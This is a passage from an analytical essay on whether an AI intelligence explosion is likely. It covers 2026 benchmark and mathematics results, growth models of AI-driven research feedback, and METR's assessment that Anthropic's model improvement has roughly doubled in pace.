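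Vinge made the boldest claim, with the fewest conditions. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his line from 1993: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Vinge thought competition would keep any government from preventing the Singularity, because a country that banned the machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. He therefore dismissed one of the defeaters Chalmers allowed for, a decision to stop. Smith is slightly more hopeful. He thinks frightened governments could slow AI down, but doesn't think they could halt it.

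### Acting on a true conditional

Whether a conditional claim is useful depends on the decision. If LeCun is right about language models, a student should hesitate to devote a career to them, and an investor should be careful with companies that rely on them entirely. Both are choosing among methods, so they need a claim about methods. A government preparing for machines more capable than people would face much the same difficulties whether those machines predicted text or learned like a brain, so it needs the overall probability that such machines will be built.

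Whether a distant date justifies waiting also depends on how long preparation takes. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gives the view of two people who expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted research to start, because they thought that ensuring a good outcome would probably take several decades. If preparation takes 30 years and the machines are 40 years away, preparation has to begin within ten years. The event being "beyond the foreseeable horizon" would then be no reason to wait. Dafoe and Russell made the same point by comparing AI to climate change, whose worst effects were also more than 25 years away.

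A small probability can be enough to justify acting. When Fermi told colleagues in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said about ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that people may die of it, and compared it to a doctor's warning about pneumonia. Rabi didn't dispute the physics or the number, only whether the risk was small enough to ignore.

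In practice, the two sides have sometimes wanted nearly the same thing. Alexander's 2015 essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk* said he didn't see a controversy "in the classical sense". He wrote that skeptics thought nobody should panic or ban AI research, though a few bright people should probably start on the early parts of the problem, and that believers recommended the same things in the opposite order. That agreement was easy when the next step was to fund a few researchers, but it is harder to keep now that companies and governments are discussing whether to slow development, which would mean large losses if the skeptics are right.

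The skeptics' dates have also moved closer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, wrote about the change in an April 2025 essay, "'Long' Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short". People with long timelines used to expect human-level AI in many decades, if ever. By 2025, she wrote, many people the field considered cautious were talking about ten or twenty years. She considered it legitimate to argue for a much longer wait, but said the burden of proof should fall on those who do.

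The estimates mostly support her. Sutskever's range ends in 2045, and Chollet expects AGI around 2030. Both dates would fall within Etzioni's 25 years if he started counting today. If a skeptic says "not soon" and means 15 years, that is about as long as it takes to plan and build a large nuclear plant, or to train specialists from the start of secondary school.

Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. He notes that in about three years AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving famous open problems in mathematics, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects steady progress at the present rate to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Ordinary technologies also tend to spread suddenly once they become useful enough in an industry, so the economy could change in jumps even if AI improves smoothly.

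He is right that a world without a runaway could still be very strange, and refuting Good's argument doesn't show that the next twenty years will be calm. But by his own reasoning, the value of slowing AI progress depends on whether a runaway is possible. He calculates that halving the pace of progress might move an explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, which he considers a small gain. If progress is steady, he thinks a slowdown could give safety research time to catch up. A government considering a slowdown therefore has to consider whether a runaway is possible.

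## How the predicted limits have held up

Skeptics have predicted specific failures of current methods, so their case is easier to check than most claims about a singularity. In 2026, AI systems did far better at unfamiliar puzzles and open mathematical problems than most forecasters expected. They improved more slowly at messy work inside companies, and there is much less evidence about learning on the job or robots in unfamiliar places.

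### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Text predictors did very badly. OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent in December 2024, and a harder second version followed in March 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the first version and 90.4 percent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

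The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experimenting what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the time that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37 percent.

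A level's score depends on how many actions the AI needed compared with a person:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as that player scores 1 percent for the level, and one that needs 26 percent more scores about 63 percent. A total of 63 percent therefore doesn't mean that the AI solved 63 percent of the games. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as the budget allows.

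| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on ARC Prize's common harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

OpenAI disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's official July score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The model had solved old open problems in mathematics but failed at games that most people can finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. In OpenAI's own test, the model scored 38.3 percent with one setting that kept its reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarized old material instead of cutting it off. That is about five times the official score, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two figures probably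 come from different sets of games.

Chollet accepted much of the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as the developer reports them and their cost. The distinction matters because, with a harness handwritten for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

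ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, therefore tried Astra both ways. On the common harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second harness used OpenAI's settings to preserve the model's reasoning. There, Astra scored 99.9 percent, and the test cost $19,000 instead of $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two scores in late October.

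AI went from scoring almost zero to nearly perfect in six months on a test designed to resist it. Even people who expected fast progress were too cautious. In July, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that AI would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. With OpenAI's settings, it took about two months.

The scores are weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense, because he defines it as skill relative to the experience used to acquire it. Anthropic trained Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and could have given it thousands of similar games to practice on. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, and found that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus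 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

That would make Opus 5 similar to Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice. It is harder to tell whether Astra is the same, because an outsider would need to test it on games from a genre that no developer has prepared for, and developers start preparing for a genre soon after somebody publishes a test of it.

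### Mathematics

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems with checkable answers. When Epoch introduced the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The correction affects the comparison, since Epoch had found errors affecting 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, but it can't explain most of a rise that large.

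Those problems had known answers. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proof about an open problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that it can. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and mathematicians had previously solved only one.

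Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 AI agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in that time. That many tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of Astra, a different model.

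Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a proof-checking program. The check gives mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't show who deserves credit for it.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using both companies' models. They were extending a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. In August they had a breakthrough, and rumors spread. OpenAI says it started its own effort on September 1 after hearing that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It also says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

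The rumor itself was useful, because a mathematician who knows that a problem has just become solvable, and roughly which one, avoids the risk of spending years on a hopeless question. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open prize problems and several others, so it didn't rely on picking the right one. But people still judged that it was the right time to try, and choosing what to work on is the part of research where evidence of AI's ability is weakest.

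On November 20, Alpöge announced a bigger result, saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, except the easily understood ones, lie on a single line. The positions of those zeros control how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers.

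The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false argument. Because a checker could accept a valid proof of an easier statement, the reviewers also confirmed that the theorem in the code was the actual hypothesis and that it rested on no unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

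Within a week, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and MIT checked the result and found no errors. The proof is almost certainly correct.

People are still a long way from understanding the proof, though. Alpöge admits that he doesn't follow all of it. By late November, Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo had written 265 pages explaining it and had not finished. In December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, whose rules were written before anyone expected such a case.

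Alpöge's account is the main evidence about how he and Claude divided the work. Over about six weeks, he steered the search toward certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, and after finishing his first degree he named proving this hypothesis as his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Nobody has shown that Claude could have succeeded without him, or that a less expert user would have got as far with it.

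Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the same result without AI. He had been sharing parts of a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians for months, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but they haven't finished checking it. If his proof is right, the proof with Claude shows AI working at the level of the best mathematicians, and much faster, but not yet beyond them.

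Whether the proof contains new ideas matters to critics who think that models only recombine what people have written. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version used many ideas people had already toyed with. On a first look, he found the approach in the November proof completely different, he told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, is less impressed so far. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did. Both may be right, since the proof is 76,000 lines of code and mathematicians can't learn from a new idea in it until someone finds it.

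LeCun's formula for compounding errors fails here because the system could find its mistakes and try again. If nothing could repair a mistake, and each of those 76,000 lines had an independent 1 percent chance of ruining the proof, the chance of a correct proof would be about one in 10^332. LeCun called the problem unfixable without a major redesign, but developers have evidently fixed it for mathematics.

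The results also weaken the argument that practice can't prepare a system for problems nobody has solved, but they don't refute it outside mathematics. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding guests change their minds, and no program can check which seating plan is correct.

### Real work

Companies' own records of their agents' abilities are much less dramatic than the mathematics. OpenAI published monthly figures on real research tasks in September and updated them in November, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam interprets these data as showing that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

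Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools is generous to OpenAI's agents. New employees also get vague instructions, and part of their job is to notice this and ask for clarification.

Naam's comparison with METR's chart is too hard on the agents. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the subject may finish the same task up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time their own specialists would need, this difference could account for up to a factor of ten in the gap. Dividing Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 times by ten leaves three or four times, or about two doublings. Naam is aware of the difference but treats the remaining gap as large. As he acknowledges, *AI 2027* warned that benchmark times and real times might diverge, though its original scenario is now off by a factor of more than 100.

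Someone who trusts the faster forecasts could also object that the 80 percent threshold is too high. At OpenAI's October success rate of 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks, a researcher who starts ten such jobs in the evening can expect four or five finished ones in the morning. That is very useful if the finished ones are easy to identify, but if checking takes an hour per job, most of the benefit is lost. Marcus's complaint about reliability makes this point, and the company data support it better than any benchmark does.

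The figures don't include Anthropic, which has published nothing this detailed. That is a serious gap, because Anthropic is the company where METR found that AI had sped up research.

There is also less information about work outside AI companies. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete whole freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. After METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, Marcus predicted that the model would score below 20 percent on this index and perhaps below 10. EconoTimes noted that when OpenAI released Astra, it gave no result for GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. That score is the most relevant to OpenAI's definition of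 AGI, which is based on economically valuable work.

### Learning on the job, and robots

A lack of memory explains some of what looked like an inability to learn. At the same "high" level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its notes and 99.9 percent when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. The network's parameters were the same in both tests. A model with fixed parameters can therefore learn the rules of a new game and use them in later levels, provided the harness retains its earlier reasoning.

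Patel's saxophone students had only written notes, so the result suggests that his analogy applies to some harnesses more than others. But a game is short, and everything worth remembering about it fits into a model's input. A person who spends two years in a job learns far more than that, much of it hard to put into words. Compaction has to discard some information, which may include a detail that matters next month. What the model learned in one game also doesn't improve its network for the next customer.

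Researchers have tried changing the parameters instead. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. The model then answered 47 percent of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage itself. But it forgot earlier passages as it trained on more, so the old problem of forgetting remains in a modern language model. The experiment also involved only reading short texts, which is much easier than learning a job.

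Robots provide a test of LeCun's view that language models lack an understanding of the physical world. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on π0.5, a system that started from a model trained on images and text and was then trained on data from robots working in about a hundred homes. In homes that were not in its training data, it often succeeded at tidying kitchens and bedrooms, and it did about as well as a version trained in those homes. It still failed with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets.

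This was real progress toward handling unfamiliar settings, and it came from extending current methods, without the abstract world models that LeCun proposes. But it is far from enough to replace a cleaner. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot later that year, it planned to have its staff remotely operate the robot for chores the robot couldn't yet do. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only in areas that their operators have chosen and prepared. LeCun's point about teenagers, who learn to drive in a few hours and can then drive almost anywhere, still holds.

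### Whether the methods were the same

Marcus doesn't accept that results like these count against his view. He credits much of the recent advance to symbolic tools, such as verifiers, harnesses and programs that run code, and he expects such techniques to work best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. People who believe in current methods see these tools as ordinary engineering around the same neural networks.

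Lean is a good example for Marcus because it isn't a neural network and nobody trained it on data. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the fuzzy, statistical computation of AI models with Lean's, which is older and strictly literal. The 17 million lines from a language model would have convinced nobody without Lean or something like it to check them.

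But Lean only checks proofs, so someone or something else has to find them. According to OpenAI, the agents had found their Navier–Stokes argument before the 17 hours of translation into Lean began. They may have used other software along the way, but the timing suggests that the network did most of the discovery and the symbolic program certified the result. Most people would give a mathematician who found a proof more credit than a strict colleague who checked it.

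The puzzle scores separate the models' contribution from the harness's more clearly. On ARC Prize's common harness, successive models went from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent, a gain that must have come mostly from the models. Switching Astra to OpenAI's settings added another 37 points, which came from the harness. The harness also supplied memory, which is different from the explicit rules Marcus has in mind. Astra did describe the games in symbols, but nobody had written those symbols for it.

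Whether the new results refute the original predictions depends on what those predictions were. If Marcus meant that a network on its own, however large, would not reason reliably, the results can't refute him, because the systems that produced them included more than a network. If he meant that the companies' approach would stall, he was wrong about puzzles and mathematics. His supporters and critics tend to argue about different predictions.

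LeCun's prediction is harder to defend. He said that models that generate text one token at a time were doomed, and as far as outsiders know, the leading models still work that way. Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools have made them better at it. If these additions count as the major redesign he said the models would need, so would almost any improvement.

Marcus's explanation leads to the new prediction that progress will stay concentrated where computers can check the work. The company data only partly fit this prediction. Most of the research tasks at OpenAI and Google involve code, the most checkable kind of office work, yet agents still often fail on tasks longer than half an hour. Messiness seems to hold them back even where tests are available. Whether networks or symbols deserve the credit matters little to the question of a singularity, because an AI company can use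 both.

### Who has forecast well

Skeptical forecasters have recently done badly on tests and mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, and specialists in AI and related fields gave it 8.6 percent. Understanding AI reports that after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of 2026. Tao had speculated in October that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved by 2050, and it was solved the next month.

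A few missed forecasts prove little, because people remember misses more readily than correct forecasts, and events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance should still happen about one time in ten. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) provides stronger evidence with its broader finding that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Williams grants that the record seems to favor the people Williams criticizes.

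That record looks different over a longer period, because some predictions came true long after their deadlines. In 1958, Herbert Simon, who later forecast that machines would take over all human work within twenty years of 1965, predicted with Allen Newell that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess program Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, after 39 years, and the theorem arguably took until 2026, so the two predictions took roughly four and seven times as long as Simon and Newell expected.

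Believers in neural networks have made the same kind of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on them, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also do other work.

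These cases suggest that AI passes well-defined tests sooner than people expect and takes over whole occupations later than they expect. The pattern comes from a handful of famous examples, so it deserves only modest weight. It fits 2026, when the same generation of models proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's help but couldn't be relied on for a half-hour task at OpenAI.

Current forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, partly because they attach different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both median views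 would therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

The institute also defined AGI very strictly, as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A single occupation where AI lags could therefore delay the date by years.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. In July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The weaker version must pass a set of tests, including a conversation test and a video game. The stronger one must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it even if AI already surpassed people at everything done on a computer.

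Both sets of answers came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. How far those proofs should move the dates depends on how well skill in mathematics predicts how a system will do in law, nursing administration or running a company, and so far it has predicted rather little.

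## Whether AI's help with AI research feeds on itself

An AI system that was good enough at AI research could set off a runaway even if it were mediocre at law and nursing administration. But helping with research is not sufficient. Engineers have used computers to design better computers since the 1960s, and the result was steady progress rather than an explosion. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive speeds up progress once. In a runaway, the faster progress leads to a better tool, which speeds up research again, and each improvement arrives sooner than the one before.

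### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation usually describe it with an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the software, and it doubles when a new training method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. R is research effort, and c is a constant. If the exponent λ is 1, doubling the research effort at a given time doubles the growth. If λ is lower, the growth less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Thorstad's best-supported objection to a runaway is that ideas become harder to find, and the exponent β describes how fast this happens. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

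While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to stop growth from slowing. If AI systems do it, better software also provides more or better researchers on the same chips. Suppose that research effort then rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and steady.

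Suppose β = 1 and the software's first doubling takes six months. With λ = 1.2, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, at every doubling, so each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 35 months. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23 percent more time than the last, and ten take 15 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so we can't tell which case is real from evidence that AI is improving itself.

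A λ of 1.2 would be unusual, because it means researchers help one another more than they duplicate work. But λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give the same ratio, and growth still speeds up, though only about half as sharply.

### Experiments need chips

So far the equation treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, and AI companies never have enough chips for all the experiments their staff want to run.

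Suppose that research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and computation. If thinking grows with A but the company has a fixed stock of chips, effort grows only as the square root of A. A runaway then requires λ/β to exceed 2. A ratio of 1.2 is no longer enough, and with β = 1 each doubling of A takes 32 percent longer than the last.

It could be worse than that, because extra thinking may be a poor substitute for experiments. Let both inputs start at 1, and let

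research effort = 2 / (1/thinking + 1/computation)

Ten times as much thinking raises research effort to 1.8. An unlimited supply of AI researchers raises it to 2 and no further.

Better software partly relieves the shortage of computing power, since a more efficient training method also lets researchers run experiments with less of it. This helps if small experiments can show what will work in a large model, but less so if researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models, which keep growing.

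The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily thinking can replace computation, using a decade of data on four AI companies. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, a company could easily substitute one for the other. In the second, which accounted for experiments needing more computation as the largest models grow, it could hardly substitute them at all. The data are too thin to show which version is right, and the answer could determine whether a runaway is possible without more chips.

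Researchers can estimate λ/β itself from periods of steady progress. If software quality and research effort both grow at constant rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. By the Epoch estimate mentioned earlier, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The ratio was 1 if research effort doubled in the same time, and 1.5 if it took a year to double. But researchers don't agree on how to measure effort. It grows much faster when measured by the computation used for experiments than by the number of researchers.

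Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values for some other kinds of software. In 2025, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They thought it about 60 percent likely that a feedback loop in software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent likely that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Their range includes both a brief burst of progress and a true explosion.

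### What the companies report

With the ratio so uncertain, people look for signs that the loop is already turning. Most of those signs come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic has published the most data on AI's help with AI research. According to its June 2026 figures, collected by Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as before. On the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these numbers, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

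In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, with people still supervising. The company used its own models for the ratings.

These figures measure the work AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives. Making one piece of training code 52 times faster doesn't make the whole company 52 times faster, and engineers have presumably already removed the easy inefficiencies from the code for their largest runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

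Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the increase in code still implies a large gain in research output. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and tried several standard economic models. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Output can grow much less than code because research also depends on other things. For example, if code counts for one third of research and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code only doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and his assumption about the value of code is a large one, since code that takes almost no effort to write is probably worth less per line.

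Productivity estimates from staff surveys are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

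We have good reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 experiment, METR had experienced open-source programmers complete 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people probably haven't gotten better at estimating how long a job would have taken without them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier figure, including doubts about what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it.

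Even if individuals gain twelvefold, the company's gain could be modest. In the formula above, twelve times as much thinking with the same computation raises research effort only 1.85 times. The formula's numbers are invented, so the result isn't evidence about Anthropic, but it shows how scarce chips could limit the effect of a dramatic change in daily work to roughly a doubling of the company's research pace.

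In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* figures, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished without help doubled between March and October. This is a better measure of skill than lines of code, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. OpenAI aims to have an AI system by March 2028 that can advance deep learning research itself.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

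METR tried to measure the pace directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

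METR had unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, training computation in each area of research, headcounts, the company's spending on AI agents over time, and records of who contributed which advances. METR also saw three internal models that had finished training between July and October, all stronger than any model available to the public.

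The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI gives more weight to programming and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics. If so, AECI more closely measures the skills that a feedback loop would use.

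Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

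METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of them could explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at the same time that Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI contributed more later.

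Most of that contribution is assistance. One researcher told METR that colleagues find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work. Claude can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The finding is more impressive in one way because the pace has doubled before AI could replace the researchers. But since humans still supply some of the effort, the simplified equation, in which AI supplies all of it, doesn't yet apply.

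METR saw no clear bottleneck, so it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, though it warned that it might have missed a bottleneck.

### How firm the doubling is

The estimated acceleration depends on the comparison, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers instead of comparing Anthropic only with its own past. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its position, so part of the rise was catching up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

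Rodriguez describes how the philosopher Toby Ord reaches 1.4 by a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Ord allows for that jump and finds that the remaining line is only 1.4 times as steep as the old one.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives Ord some support. Until Opus 4.6, the company's best AECI score had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead, but Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 benefited from Mythos' help, so a score this close to the old trend is hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop. However, Opus 4.7 was never Anthropic's most capable model, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving.

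The three unreleased models are evidence against Ord's view. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show one step at Mythos and otherwise normal progress, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule this out. The system card for Opus 5.5, published a few weeks before METR's assessment, estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. The acceleration seems to be increasing, but all three values fall within METR's confidence interval, so the rise could also be due to chance.

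Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR's main reason for its conclusion is in the evidence Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores are just the part left public. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to challenge the result using public data but ended up convinced of it.

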